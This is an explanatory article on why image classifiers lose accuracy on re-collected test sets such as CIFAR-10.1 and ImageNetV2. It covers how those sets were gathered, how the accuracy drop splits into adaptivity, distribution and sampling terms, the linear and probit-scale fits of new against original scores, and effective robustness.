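# Accuracy drops on re-collected benchmark test sets: ImageNetV2, CIFAR-10.1 and similar reproductions

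## What is a re-collected test set, and why build one?

A re-collected test set is a new set of labelled examples that researchers gather by following the procedure behind an existing test set as closely as they can. They then run existing models on it and compare the new scores with the old ones. The two best-known cases come from image classification, the task of naming what a photograph shows. CIFAR-10.1 (2018) re-creates the test set of CIFAR-10, and ImageNetV2 (2019) re-creates that of ImageNet, a much larger benchmark. Benjamin Recht, Rebecca Roelofs, Ludwig Schmidt and Vaishaal Shankar, based mostly at the University of California, Berkeley, built both. Every model they tried did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

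### Training sets, test sets and accuracy

An image classifier takes a picture and outputs a label from a fixed list. Developers train it on a training set, a large collection of correctly labeled images, and then measure it on a test set of images kept out of training. Without that separation, a model could score perfectly by memorizing the answers. Accuracy is the share of test images that the model labels correctly. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, many of them hard to tell apart, so researchers usually report two accuracy figures for it. Top-1 accuracy counts an image as correct if the model's first guess matches the image's assigned label, and top-5 accuracy counts it if any of the first five guesses does.

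A benchmark consists of a public training set, a public test set, and a score for ranking models. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) calls benchmarks the "iron rule" of machine learning, meaning that a new method gains acceptance largely by beating the best existing score. The phrase comes from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt.

A test score matters as an estimate of how the model will do on images that nobody has collected yet. Statisticians treat the test set as a random draw from a population, here an enormous pool of possible labelled images. The model has some true accuracy over the whole pool, and the test score approximates it. This reasoning holds only if future images come from the same population as the test images and the model does not depend on which images were drawn for the test set. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018)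 describes the resulting match between test score and true accuracy as "arguably the core assumption underlying machine learning".

A confidence interval is a range around the measured accuracy that shows how far luck alone could move the score. A 95% interval is calculated so that, over many repeated draws of the test set, at least 95% of such intervals contain the true accuracy. Larger test sets give narrower intervals. For example, with 2,000 images and a measured accuracy of 90%, the 95% interval runs from 88.6% to 91.3%.

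### How CIFAR-10 and ImageNet came about

CIFAR-10 is a cleaned-up subset of a much noisier image collection, which Torralba, Fergus and Freeman describe in *80 million tiny images*. They sent about 75,000 English nouns to seven image search engines and shrank the results to 32 by 32 pixels. The nouns came from WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning and arranges them from general to specific. They downloaded images for more than eight months and, after removing duplicates, had 79,302,017, each labeled with the noun that had retrieved it. These labels were unreliable. In a hand-checked sample, only about 44% of the images beyond the hundredth search result matched the query.

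In *Learning Multiple Layers of Features from Tiny Images*, Krizhevsky (2009) reports paying students to filter part of this collection to get reliable labels. Each student received a class, such as ship, and went through all the images filed under that word and its more specific WordNet relatives (cargo ship, ocean liner, frigate), removing those that did not belong. The main test in the eight-point instruction sheet was whether the student would be "quite likely" to say the category name when asked for a single basic category for the main object. Students had to reject line drawings and pictures with two equally prominent objects, but could keep images with odd viewpoints or cluttered backgrounds. They were also told that wrongly including an image was worse than wrongly leaving one out. Krizhevsky paid by the hour so that students had no reason to rush, and the organisers then checked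 every label themselves and removed duplicates.

The result was 60,000 images in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Krizhevsky then split each class at random into 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images, so the CIFAR-10 training and test sets come from the same population.

ImageNet also started from WordNet, but used full-size photographs and far more categories. In *ImageNet*, Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) planned to illustrate most of WordNet's roughly 80,000 noun concepts with 500 to 1,000 clean images each. Only about one search result in ten was accurate, so they gathered over 10,000 candidates per concept on average. Search engines limit the number of results per query, so the team ran additional queries, adding words from the parent concept (for "whippet", also "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound") and translating queries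 into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, filtered the candidate images. Each worker saw a set of images with a definition of the concept and a link to its Wikipedia article, and marked the images that contained the concept. As *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) points out, the search query had already set the label an image would get if it was included, so workers only accepted or rejected that label and were not asked to name what the image showed.

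An image entered the dataset if it won a "convincing majority" of votes, and the majority required varied by class. For each concept, the team first had at least ten workers vote on a sample of images, then used those votes to estimate how likely an image with a given tally was to show the concept. Two votes in favour and none against meant a 97% chance for "cat" but only 83% for "Burmese cat", which fewer people can recognise. Workers then voted on each remaining image until the estimate passed a preset threshold.

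"ImageNet" usually refers to the benchmark from the 2012 edition of an annual competition, which is smaller than this database, according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) gives its size as 1,000 classes, with 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images (normally meant for tuning) and 100,000 test images. The training images came from the existing database. For validation and testing, the organisers used the same strategy to collect additional images from the photo-hosting site Flickr and other search engines, then divided them at random. The training images therefore share only a collection procedure with the test images, which is a weaker link than in CIFAR-10. Labelling errors seemed rare, as Russakovsky and colleagues found five in the 1,500 test images they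 checked by hand.

The organisers kept the labels of the test images secret, so most researchers developed and scored their models on the 50,000 validation images, whose labels were public. In practice, these validation images became the ImageNet test set, and ImageNetV2 is modelled on them.

### Why researchers distrusted the old test sets

A test set gives an unbiased estimate of a model's accuracy when the model's makers have never looked at results on it. By 2018, hardly any CIFAR-10 or ImageNet model met that condition. Researchers had worked on both benchmarks for almost ten years. Within a project, they tried different settings, such as the number of layers, and kept whichever scored best on the test images. They also built on improvements reported in earlier papers. Although no model had trained on the test images, information about those images had leaked into the choice of models.

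Adaptive overfitting is the inflation of test scores that occurs when people choose or tune models by looking at results on the same test set. If a hundred models all have a true accuracy of 90% and make independent errors, their scores on a test set of 10,000 images will have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and the best score will typically be about 0.75 points too high. A researcher who publishes the top-scoring model will then report an improvement that doesn't exist. If the next researcher starts from that model and repeats the process, the excess can grow.

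Statisticians had warned about this for some time. As a remedy, *The reusable holdout* (Google Research, 2015) proposed letting analysts access held-out data only through a differentially private algorithm, which mathematically guarantees that no single data point can change the output by much. The common image benchmarks had no such restriction. Anyone could download the CIFAR-10 test images and labels and score as many models as they liked. Mania, Miller and colleagues later described machine learning as reusing test data well beyond what statistical bounds permit.

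The cleanest check would have been a second test set, split off at random from the original collection and left unused for a decade. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, knew of none for either benchmark, so they repeated the collection as the next best option. If the old scores were sound and the repeat was faithful, each model should get about the same accuracy on both sets, apart from sampling error. If years of tuning had overfitted models to the old sets, the newest models should lose the most accuracy, because they came after the most tuning. Their advantage over older models would shrink on the new images or, in the extreme case, vanish.

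There were reasons to expect different results on the two benchmarks. CIFAR-10 is small and experimenting on it takes little compute, so it had probably gone through more tuning and might show more overfitting. ImageNet has about 24 times as many training images and a far wider variety of scenes, and the conventional wisdom was that models trained on it would perform better on new images.

### Three possible sources of a drop

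Accuracy can fall on a re-collected set for reasons other than overfitting, and the 2019 paper separates them with a short piece of algebra. Fix one model. Let S be the original test set and D the population behind it, and let S′ be the new test set and D′ the population behind that. Write A for the model's accuracy on any of these. Then:

A(S) − A(S′) = (A(S) − A(D)) + (A(D) − A(D′)) + (A(D′) − A(S′))

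accuracy drop = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + sampling error

(Recht and colleagues use error rates in place of accuracies, which only flips the signs, and they call the last term the generalization gap.)

The adaptivity gap is the amount by which the model's old test score exceeds its true accuracy on the old population. Adaptive overfitting makes it large. The distribution gap is the difference between the model's true accuracies on the two populations. It is large if the new procedure tends to produce images that are harder for the model, even if the procedure differs only slightly from the original. Sampling error is the chance difference between the model's score on the new set and its true accuracy on the new population.

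The equation is true by construction, since A(D) and A(D′) each appear once with a plus and once with a minus. It can't be used to determine which term dominates, and neither can the scores of a single model. Suppose a model scores 93% on the old set and 85% on the new one. Its true accuracy may have been 85% on both populations, with tuning inflating the old score by eight points. Or the old score may have been accurate and the new population eight points harder. Both explanations predict the same two scores, and we can't measure A(D) and A(D′) directly because nobody can test a model on a whole population.

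Sampling error is the one term that can be calculated directly. The existing models were developed without the new images, so ordinary statistics applies. For a test set of n images and a true accuracy p, the standard error of the score is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. This is largest when p is one half, where the 10,000 images of ImageNetV2 give a standard error of 0.5 points and a 95% confidence interval of about 1 point either way. Even a 99.99% interval extends only about 2 points either way. A drop of 11 points would be 22 standard errors, which is too large to be due to chance.

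The original test set also has sampling error, which the equation includes in the adaptivity gap. For 50,000 images, this error is less than half a percentage point in either direction at 95% confidence, which is too small to explain the accuracy drop.

"Chance" here means random draws from a fixed population. If the people repeating the procedure consistently favoured awkward photographs, the effect would not average out with more images, and it would count towards the distribution gap. This could happen without anyone breaking a written rule, because two careful people can follow Krizhevsky's instruction sheet exactly and still disagree about when someone would be "quite likely" to say "ship".

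The explanation must therefore be the adaptivity gap, the distribution gap or both, and the two have different consequences. An adaptivity gap would mean that researchers had overfitted to the benchmarks, which fresh test sets or stricter access rules could cure. A distribution gap is more awkward because the new images came from the same sources, under the same class names and labelling instructions. They fit the collection description, which is everything written down about how the original dataset was gathered, filtered and labelled, about as well as the old images do. This leaves open what a model's accuracy depends on if it scores differently on two datasets that satisfy the same description.

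## How were CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2 made, and where did the written protocols fall short?

For both benchmarks, Recht and colleagues followed the published collection description and made their own decisions where it was incomplete. They took new images from the original sources rather than from another dataset, such as Open Images, because every dataset has its own biases and because some objects, such as cars and mobile phones, have changed in appearance since the late 2000s. They also completed each set before scoring any model on it, so that their choice of images would not depend on which ones models got right or wrong.

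### CIFAR-10.1: new images from the old keywords

Recht and colleagues first looked up the keyword (the search noun) that had retrieved each CIFAR-10 image. This was easy because every CIFAR-10 image has an exact copy in Tiny Images, the larger collection CIFAR-10 was drawn from, where each picture has a keyword attached.

The most common keyword in the airplane class is "stealth bomber" and the third most common is "stealth fighter". Together they account for about one in six airplanes in the original test set, and both planes have a very distinctive shape. Someone who knew only the class name "airplane" would probably have collected far more airliners. Similarly, the pictures under "fire truck" are mostly red, which sets them apart from the other trucks. Krizhevsky's report explains that the students looked through images under the class name and its more specific WordNet terms, but it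 doesn't give the proportion of images from each keyword, which was recorded only in the dataset itself.

Some of the traced keywords don't fit the written procedure. A few cat pictures were traced to "nougat" and "bedspread", and a few automobile pictures to "door" and "gallery", none of which is a kind of cat or car. Perhaps the same picture was listed under two keywords and the search found the wrong copy, or perhaps the students worked from a wider list than the report describes.

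Recht and colleagues kept the 25 most common keywords in each class, 250 in total, which cover more than 95% of CIFAR-10. They left out rare keywords because models had seen few such images in training, and including them might have made the new set harder by accident. The CIFAR-10 images outside these 250 keywords include a disproportionate number of ships, so ships make up 8% of the new set instead of 10%. TensorFlow's dataset catalogue lists this version, version 4, as having 2,021 images.

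The authors later made a version 6 from the top 50 keywords, with exactly 200 images per class, and models score almost the same on it as on version 4. They report in the *CIFAR-10.1* release notes that the two versions share more than 90% of their images, and they recommend version 6 for future work. The main published results use version 4 because it was the first version they tested any model on. The missing version numbers were internal releases or variants they did not pursue.

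Two of the new authors copied the original division of labour between students and researchers. "Author A" played the student, following the original instruction sheet, and picked about 9,000 candidates from the pictures that CIFAR-10 had not used. "Author B" played the researcher and threw out any picture that seemed unclear or contrary to the instructions. When too few pictures remained for a keyword, Author A picked more. Recht and colleagues concede that some of the criteria are subjective, so a different Author B would have kept a somewhat different set.

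Author A had one advantage over the students, a purpose-built interface that first displayed the existing CIFAR-10 images for each keyword. Author A could therefore imitate features of the old images that no instruction mentions. But the students had already been through the same keywords, and if they had taken the clearest pictures, the ones left would be harder. To limit this problem, the authors stopped at about 2,000 images, roughly 3% of the size of CIFAR-10. Supply seems to have been adequate, since "alley cat" was the only keyword for which Author A had to look at every available picture. Even so, the suitable pictures that remained may have been harder than the ones the students had taken.

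The authors then drew images at random from the approved pool, giving each keyword almost the same share as in CIFAR-10. Stealth bombers, for instance, make up 0.94% of the new set and 0.92% of the original test set.

The last step was to remove near-duplicates, pictures that are almost identical. A near-duplicate of a training image tests a model's memory more than its ability to handle new pictures. Krizhevsky had compared images pixel by pixel and rejected those that were too similar. His threshold, which the report does not state, was loose enough to catch re-saved copies of the same file.

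Recht and colleagues used the same pixel distance to find the ten nearest neighbours of every new image, then judged by eye which were near-duplicates. They counted two images as near-duplicates if both showed the same object in the same pose, even if the zoom, colours or position differed slightly. By this standard, about 8% of the 10,000 original test images are near-duplicates of training images, although this can explain at most one point of the accuracy drop. Barz and Denzler (2020), who built a cleaned-up test set for *Do We Train on Test Data?*, accept the same rule against duplicates but found that only 3.25% of test images break it. That is less than half the share Recht and colleagues found, even though it includes duplicates within the test set.

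A third team would have trouble collecting another CIFAR-10 test set from the same source, Tiny Images. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *CIFAR-10* page, that dataset has since been retracted because image datasets taken from the web may contain sensitive information.

### ImageNetV2: 208,145 candidates from Flickr

For ImageNetV2, Recht and colleagues modeled the new test set on ImageNet's validation set. The public validation labels let them see what each class contained, and the images came almost entirely from Flickr, which allows detailed searches. The published description mentions Flickr together with other search engines, but Alex Berg, a co-author of that description, told them in a personal communication how large Flickr's share was.

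The ImageNetV2 team searched Flickr separately for each of a class's WordNet synonyms, as the ImageNet team had done. They wanted ten images per class and expected about one result in ten to be usable, so they began with up to 100 results per class.

The ImageNetV2 team searched for images from the year right after the benchmark's public release, 11 July 2012 to 11 July 2013. Searching the same years as the ImageNet team would have avoided any change over time in what people photograph. But the ImageNet team might already have taken most of the good pictures from those years, and the rest might include near-copies of ImageNet images that are hard to detect. The ImageNetV2 team stopped at 10,000 images partly because a larger set would have required a longer period, and so a larger shift in time.

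Flickr can sort search results by relevance, "interestingness" or date, and Recht and colleagues sorted by upload date. By 2018, Flickr's relevance ranking may have relied on models trained on ImageNet. The top results would then have been the pictures that such models recognise most easily, which would have biased the new test set in the models' favour. The ImageNet team could not have faced this problem, since no models trained on ImageNet existed when they began. A later team may therefore have to depart from the original procedure to keep the test fair.

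For some classes, the first search did not find enough usable pictures. The ImageNetV2 team then used the original ImageNet team's two remedies, parent-class words and translated queries. They also took up to 200 results, extended the search period by a year, joined compound words ("dialphone" for "dial phone") and picked alternative search words by hand. Altogether they collected 208,145 candidates, about 21 for each image in the final set.

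Sorting by date filled the class "horizontal bar", a piece of gymnastics equipment, with similar shots of the same scene, because the search period included the 2012 Olympics. The authors removed these shots as near-duplicates because the original validation set has very few such clusters.

They also searched for near-copies of ImageNet images, using three measures of similarity: pixel distance, the distance between features extracted by an existing neural network, and a standard index of structural similarity. For each candidate, they found the 30 nearest neighbours on each measure and inspected the pairs that fell below certain cut-offs. As far as they knew, again from Berg, the ImageNet team had used only pixel distance. They accepted the risk that a stricter check would shift the distribution slightly, because a test image with a near-copy in ImageNet would defeat the purpose of the experiment.

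### Collecting votes without the original thresholds

Recht and colleagues next asked Mechanical Turk workers which candidate images showed the class. The task closely followed the original, and each worker saw a grid of 48 images and ticked those that contained the object. Clutter and partly hidden objects were acceptable, but drawings and paintings were not. The layout differed slightly in that the new page showed the images in more detail and workers had to scroll through it, whereas the old grid fitted on one screen.

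At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who selected it is the image's selection frequency. A faithful repetition would apply the ImageNet team's vote threshold for each class, but the ImageNet publications do not list these thresholds. Someone could in principle recalculate them, but the clearest account of the algorithm that the ImageNetV2 team found, in Jia Deng's doctoral thesis, is a summary that omits details such as the number of images used and how the algorithm groups them into bins.

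Even the exact thresholds might not have helped. The ImageNet team employed more than 49,000 workers from 167 countries, and nobody could reassemble that workforce in 2018. If the new workers selected images more freely or cautiously than the old ones, the same threshold would produce a different mix of images. Workers also have to interpret definitions that do not always separate the classes. For example, an Indian elephant with prominent tusks fits both the "Indian elephant" class and the "tusker" class, which covers any mammal with prominent tusks.

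The ImageNetV2 team addressed this by having the new workers judge the original images as well. Every grid included at least six original validation images, three from the class in question and three from a related class. The team also resized the new images to the most common size of the original ones, so that the originals would not stand out. This gave them selection frequencies for at least 20 of the 50 original images in each class, from the same pool of workers that judged the new candidates.

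The classes differed widely. Familiar, well-defined ones such as "African elephant" tended to have selection frequencies between 0.8 and 1.0. The class "nail", meaning the metal fastener, had much lower ones because workers often confused it with fingernails. Matching a single average for the whole dataset would have ignored these differences, so the authors matched each class separately:

1. They sorted the original images that the workers had judged into five bins by selection frequency (below 0.2, from 0.2 to 0.4, and so on).
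2. They worked out how many of the ten new images should come from each bin. If half of the original images were in the top bin, for example, five of the new ones would be too.
3. They drew that number of candidates at random from each bin. When a bin ran out, they used the next higher one, which made the test set slightly easier but affected only 0.8% of the images.

MatchedFrequency, the main ImageNetV2 test set, has an average selection frequency of 0.73, compared with 0.71 for the original validation images. But with about ten votes per image, noise in the votes can bias this match.

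To see how much this step mattered, the authors built two more test sets from the same candidates. Threshold0.7 is a sample of the images with a selection frequency of at least 0.7, and TopImages contains the ten images in each class with the highest selection frequency. Models' average top-1 accuracy differs by about 14 points between TopImages and MatchedFrequency, although both consist of correctly labelled Flickr photographs that, on average, more than 70% of workers had selected.

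### Documented and undocumented choices

The table compares what the original descriptions specify with what the new authors had to settle themselves.

| Step | In the original description | Decided by the new authors |
|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10.1** | | |
| Keywords | Class name and more specific WordNet nouns | The 25 commonest per class, in proportions measured from CIFAR-10 |
| Choosing images | Eight-point instruction sheet, then a check by the researchers | Who plays each role; what counts as unclear; showing the old images first |
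| Near-duplicates | Pixel distance, with no threshold given | Same object in the same pose, judged by eye |
| **ImageNetV2** | | |
| Source | Flickr and other search engines | Flickr only |
| Search terms | WordNet synonyms, parent-class words, translations | Joined compounds and hand-picked words |
| Search settings | Collection before the 2012 release | Uploads from the following year, extended to two where necessary; sorting by upload date |
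| Near-duplicates | Removed, apparently by pixel distance | Three similarity measures, each with its own cut-off |
| Annotators | Mechanical Turk workers of the time | Workers available in 2018, at least ten per image |
| Accepting an image | Class-specific vote thresholds, unpublished; algorithm in outline | Selection frequencies matched in five bins per class |

Some of these gaps would have been easy to close by publishing code, which could have preserved the ImageNet thresholds, the binning rule and the search settings. Recht and colleagues recommend that dataset creators publish all the code they used, because there are too many design choices to document fully in a paper. For CIFAR-10.1, they released their own code and intermediate files so that others can rerun a single step.

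Code doesn't record how strict the annotators were, so the authors suggest giving annotators a standard test, such as classifying a common set of images, and publishing the results with the dataset. A later team could then check whether its own annotators are stricter or more lenient. The validation images in the ImageNetV2 grids allowed a similar check after the fact, but they could only show how the 2018 workers judged the old images, not how the original workers would have judged the new ones.

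Better records also help only with choices people know they are making. A dataset has many properties nobody chose, and the researchers found one while checking pictures of sharks.

### The great white sharks

After sampling the new ImageNet images, Recht and colleagues reviewed every one. Their review page showed the ten new images of a class above ten random validation images of the same class. They removed drawings, heavily edited or blurry pictures, pictures in which the object was very small, and images that did not represent the class or looked markedly different from the originals. They then drew replacements, sometimes after new Flickr searches, and reviewed the set again. The process took 33 rounds, most of which changed only a few images.

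In one round, about half of the images for "great white shark" showed models in museums or statues outdoors rather than live sharks in the water. The original validation set had fewer such images.

The pictures of model sharks did not clearly break any written rule. They came from Flickr through the same kind of search as the rest, and they were photographs rather than drawings. The workers' instructions asked for images containing an object of the class, but didn't specify whether a life-size model counts. As far as anyone knows, the ImageNet team never decided that most of its shark images should show live sharks. That proportion presumably came from what people had uploaded and which pictures the searches returned, and nobody recorded it because there was no reason to think about it.

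The authors removed some of the artificial sharks from the candidate pool and sampled new shark images to replace them. They had no target number, so they also had to judge how many to leave. The effect on the overall scores must have been tiny, since five images out of 10,000 can change accuracy by at most 0.05 points.

The shark hanging from a museum ceiling was easy to spot with the old images on the same page for comparison. A small difference in lighting, or in how much of the frame the animal fills, would be much harder to spot by comparing ten images with ten others, but models might still be sensitive to it.

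Removing images because they look different from the old ones makes the new set depend on the researchers' judgment as well as on the procedure, so another group would end up with different images. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that some of their decisions were subjective, but they doubt that a more hands-off approach would have been more meaningful. They think an accuracy drop caused mainly by an excess of black-and-white photographs, for example, might not have been an interesting finding. They preferred to remove the differences they could easily see and then measure the effect.

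### Accuracy before and after the review

They could measure this because they had saved the list of images after each round. After settling on the final version, they ran a ResNet, a widely used type of neural network, on the earlier ones. Its top-1 accuracy rose by about 4 points over the course of the review, so the review made the test set easier, as one would expect when people remove wrong and blurry images. ResNets lose roughly 11 to 13 points on the final version, so without the review they would have lost about 15 to 17.

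Recht and colleagues also ran all their models on the first version, which nobody had yet reviewed. Accuracy dropped there too, and the models' new scores followed their old ones in the same regular way as on the final version. This is good evidence that the drop did not come from picking awkward images during the review. The earlier steps could still have caused it, because every version used the same approach to searching Flickr and the same method of matching votes, so if either had made the images harder, the first version would also show the drop.

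## How large are the accuracy drops, and do better models avoid them?

In 2019, Recht and colleagues tested more than 30 models on CIFAR-10.1 and more than 60 on ImageNetV2, and every model scored lower than it had on the original test set. The models covered about a decade of research, from AlexNet, an early neural network, to the most accurate systems of 2018. Wherever possible, the team downloaded trained models instead of training its own. For comparison, it also built random-features models for CIFAR-10 and Fisher-vector models for ImageNet, the kinds of systems that led each benchmark before convolutional neural networks.

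### The 2019 scores

The table shows a selection of the results. Accuracies are in percent, and the ImageNet figures are top-1.

| Model | Original set | New set | Drop | Rank, old → new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | |
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 | 1 → 1 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | 95.9 | 89.7 | 6.2 | 16 → 14 |
| ResNet-110 | 93.5 | 85.2 | 8.3 | 23 → 24 |
| cuda-convnet | 88.5 | 77.5 | 11.0 | 30 → 30 |
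| Random features | 85.6 | 73.1 | 12.5 | 31 → 31 |
| **ImageNet** | | | | |
| PNASNet (large) | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 | 1 → 3 |
| NASNet (large) | 82.5 | 72.2 | 10.3 | 4 → 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 | 21 → 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 12.3 | 43 → 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 | 64 → 64 |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1 | 24.1 | 11.0 | 65 → 65 |

On ImageNet, the top-5 accuracy of the best model, from 2018, fell from 96% on the original images to 90% on the new ones. The best entries in the ImageNet competition had scored 89% in 2013 and 93% in 2014 on the original images. Recht and colleagues put the loss at roughly five years of progress.

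The rankings barely changed, so someone choosing a model by its new score would have made nearly the same choice as with the original score. The largest move in the table is NASNet's rise from fourth to first place on ImageNet, which means little because NASNet and PNASNet were 0.4 points apart on the old images and have the same score on the new ones.

Whether better CIFAR-10 models avoid the drop depends partly on how it is measured. They lost fewer percentage points of accuracy, but they started with fewer errors, and those errors grew by a larger factor. The best model's error rate almost tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while the error rate of a random features model less than doubled, from 14.4% to 26.9%.

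### A straight line through the scores

A model's original accuracy predicts its new accuracy well. Recht and colleagues fitted a straight line to each benchmark, with accuracies in percent:

CIFAR-10: new = 1.69 × original − 72.7

ImageNet: new = 1.11 × original − 20.2

ResNet-110 scored 93.5 on the original CIFAR-10 test set, so the first formula gives 1.69 × 93.5 − 72.7 = 85.3 on the new test set. The measured score was 85.2. For ResNet-152 on ImageNet, the second formula gives 1.11 × 78.3 − 20.2 = 66.7, and the measured score was 67.0.

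The 95% confidence interval for the slope of new accuracy against original accuracy is 1.63 to 1.76 on CIFAR-10 and 1.07 to 1.19 on ImageNet, though the ImageNet slope also depends on how one treats noise in the annotators' votes. Both intervals are above 1, so each extra point on the original test set came with more than one extra point on the new one. Heavy tuning to the old images would produce the opposite. The drop shrinks as models improve, by 0.69 points for each point of original accuracy on CIFAR-10 but by only 0.11 on ImageNet. On the fitted lines, a model with a perfect original score would still get only 96.3% on CIFAR-10.1 and 90.8% on ImageNetV2.

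The lines fit less well at the ends of the range. The CIFAR-10 formula predicts 93.6% for the best model, which scored 95.5%. The ImageNet formula predicts 18.8% for Fisher vectors, which scored 24.1%. Both scores are above their lines, which suggests that the true relationship is slightly curved.

### The same drop on a different scale

Percentages are an awkward scale for comparing weak models with strong ones. Going from 50% to 51% accuracy removes one error in fifty, while going from 98% to 99% removes half of all errors. Statisticians often deal with this by stretching the scale near its ends, for example with the probit transform. Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) that lies below z. The probit of an accuracy p, written Φ⁻¹(p), is the z for which Φ(z) = p. Accuracies of 50%, 84.1% and 97.7% have probits of 0, 1 and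 2.

Recht and colleagues found that straight lines fit their data better on this scale:

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = u × Φ⁻¹(original accuracy) + v

Here u and v are constants for a given pair of test sets. The relationship holds for all the ImageNet models tested, whose accuracies on the original test set range from 21% to 83%.

On the probit scale, the models in the table drop by similar amounts within each benchmark. The best CIFAR-10 model falls from 2.144 to 1.695, a drop of 0.45. Random features also drop by 0.45 and ResNet-110 by 0.47, although in percentage points the three drops are 2.9, 12.5 and 8.3 respectively. All the ImageNet models in the table drop by between 0.31 and 0.36, and the strongest ones by about 0.35.

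On the probit scale, the better models of 2019 dropped by about the same distance as the others. The two slopes also look more alike on this scale. Most CIFAR-10 models were near the top of the accuracy range, where a fixed distance in probits corresponds to fewer percentage points as accuracy rises, so the drop in points shrank quickly. The ImageNet models were nearer the middle, where the same distance corresponds to a similar number of points for every model. Measured in probits, CIFAR-10.1 is the larger shift, even though the best CIFAR-10 model lost only 2.9 points.

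### A model with skill and difficulty

To illustrate how such a line could arise, Recht and colleagues describe a simple model in which each image has a difficulty τ and each classifier has a skill s. Both are single numbers. The probability that the classifier gets the image right is Φ(s − τ), so it is 50% when skill equals difficulty and rises towards 100% as skill pulls ahead. The rest of the derivation takes four steps:

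1. Think of each attempt as including some luck Z, drawn from a standard normal distribution. The classifier is right when Z is at most s − τ, or equivalently when Z + τ is at most s. This happens with probability Φ(s − τ), as required.
2. Suppose the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The sum of two independent normal variables is also normal, so Z + τ has mean μ and variance σ² + 1.
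3. The classifier's accuracy on the whole test set is the probability that Z + τ is at most s, which is Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)). Its probit, a, is therefore (s − μ)/√(σ² + 1).
4. Now take two test sets, with means μ₁ and μ₂ and variances σ₁² and σ₂². The first gives s = μ₁ + a₁√(σ₁² + 1). Putting this into the formula for the second makes the skill disappear:

a₂ = u × a₁ + v, where u = √(σ₁² + 1)/√(σ₂² + 1) and v = (μ₁ − μ₂)/√(σ₂² + 1)

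This is the same straight line on the probit scale for every classifier. Because its slope, u, is always positive, the ranking of classifiers cannot change. If the new images are harder on average but vary equally in difficulty, u is 1 and every classifier drops by the same number of probits, which roughly matches the 2019 scores.

For example, if both test sets have a variance of 1 and the mean difficulty rises from 0 to 0.5, then u = 1 and v = −0.5/√2, or about −0.35. ResNet-152's original accuracy of 78.3% has a probit of 0.78, which falls to 0.43, or 66.6%, close to the measured 67.0%. The same shift gives 72.4% for PNASNet (72.2% measured) and 23.1% for Fisher vectors (24.1% measured). It therefore fits both ends of the ImageNet range to within about one point, while the line in percentages missed Fisher vectors by five points.

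The good fit does not confirm the model's explanation. Recht and colleagues write that their model "should not be seen as the true explanation", and they chose the normal curve mainly because it makes the algebra easy. Other S-shaped functions would also lead to a straight line. The scores also can't show how much harder the new images are, because a large rise in average difficulty among images that vary widely in difficulty produces the same line as a smaller rise among more uniform ones. The model also doesn't explain what makes an image difficult.

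It also assumes that one kind of skill is enough to describe a classifier. If one classifier were unusually good with odd camera angles and another with poor lighting, a new set with more odd angles would move the first up relative to the second, and the points would scatter around the line. The tight fit suggests that the 2019 models differed little in such strengths, or that the differences averaged out over thousands of images.

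The team drew two easier ImageNet test sets from the same Flickr candidates, and the results on them give some support to the idea of a shift in difficulty. The table shows how the models' average accuracy changed from the original validation set.

| Test set | Change in top-1 (points) | Change in top-5 (points) | Average selection frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopImages | +2.1 | +1.8 | 0.93 |
| Threshold0.7 | −3.2 | −1.2 | 0.85 |
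| MatchedFrequency | −11.8 | −8.2 | 0.73 |

On each of the three ImageNetV2 test sets, models' scores follow a straight line when plotted against their original scores. Choosing images that more annotators had selected moved the line up without changing the models' order. But selection frequency, at least as the team measured it, can't fully explain difficulty, since MatchedFrequency has almost the same average selection frequency as the original set and models still lose 11.8 points on it.

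### Effective robustness

Because original accuracy predicts new accuracy this well, a model may score high on the new set simply because it is more accurate overall, without coping especially well with new images. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two imaginary models. One falls from 80% to 75% and the other from 90% to 76%. The second scores higher on the new set even though it lost 14 points and the first lost five.

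They therefore defined effective robustness as the accuracy on a shifted test set beyond what a model's original accuracy predicts:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ and acc₂ are the accuracies of model f on the original and shifted sets, and β is the trend among ordinary models. A model on the trend has an effective robustness of zero, however accurate it is. With the 2019 ImageNet line as β, ResNet-152 has an effective robustness of 67.0 − 66.7 = 0.3 points. Taori and colleagues fitted β on a logit scale, which stretches the ends of the accuracy range much as the probit scale does. They used only models trained on the standard ImageNet training set without special measures for robustness.

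A technique can raise effective robustness and still be useless, for instance by lowering accuracy on both test sets but more on the original. They therefore also defined relative robustness, the change in accuracy on the shifted set when the technique is added to a given model. A useful technique should improve both effective and relative robustness.

They then collected 204 ImageNet models and looked for any that rose above the trend. The collection included 78 standard models, 86 with some technique meant to make them more robust, and 30 trained on much more data than usual. Original accuracy predicted ImageNetV2 accuracy almost perfectly among the standard models, with an r² of 1.00 to two decimal places. (r² is the share of the variation in one quantity that a fitted line accounts for. It does not measure the size of the drop, because points can lie exactly on a line that is far below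 equal accuracy.)

The robustness techniques hardly helped with natural changes of dataset. Most had been developed against artificial changes, such as added noise, blur, simulated fog or tiny pixel changes calculated to fool a model, and success on those rarely carried over. Recht and colleagues had already seen a hint of this on CIFAR-10, where a model trained to resist calculated pixel changes fell almost exactly on the line relating the other models' accuracy on the original and new test sets.

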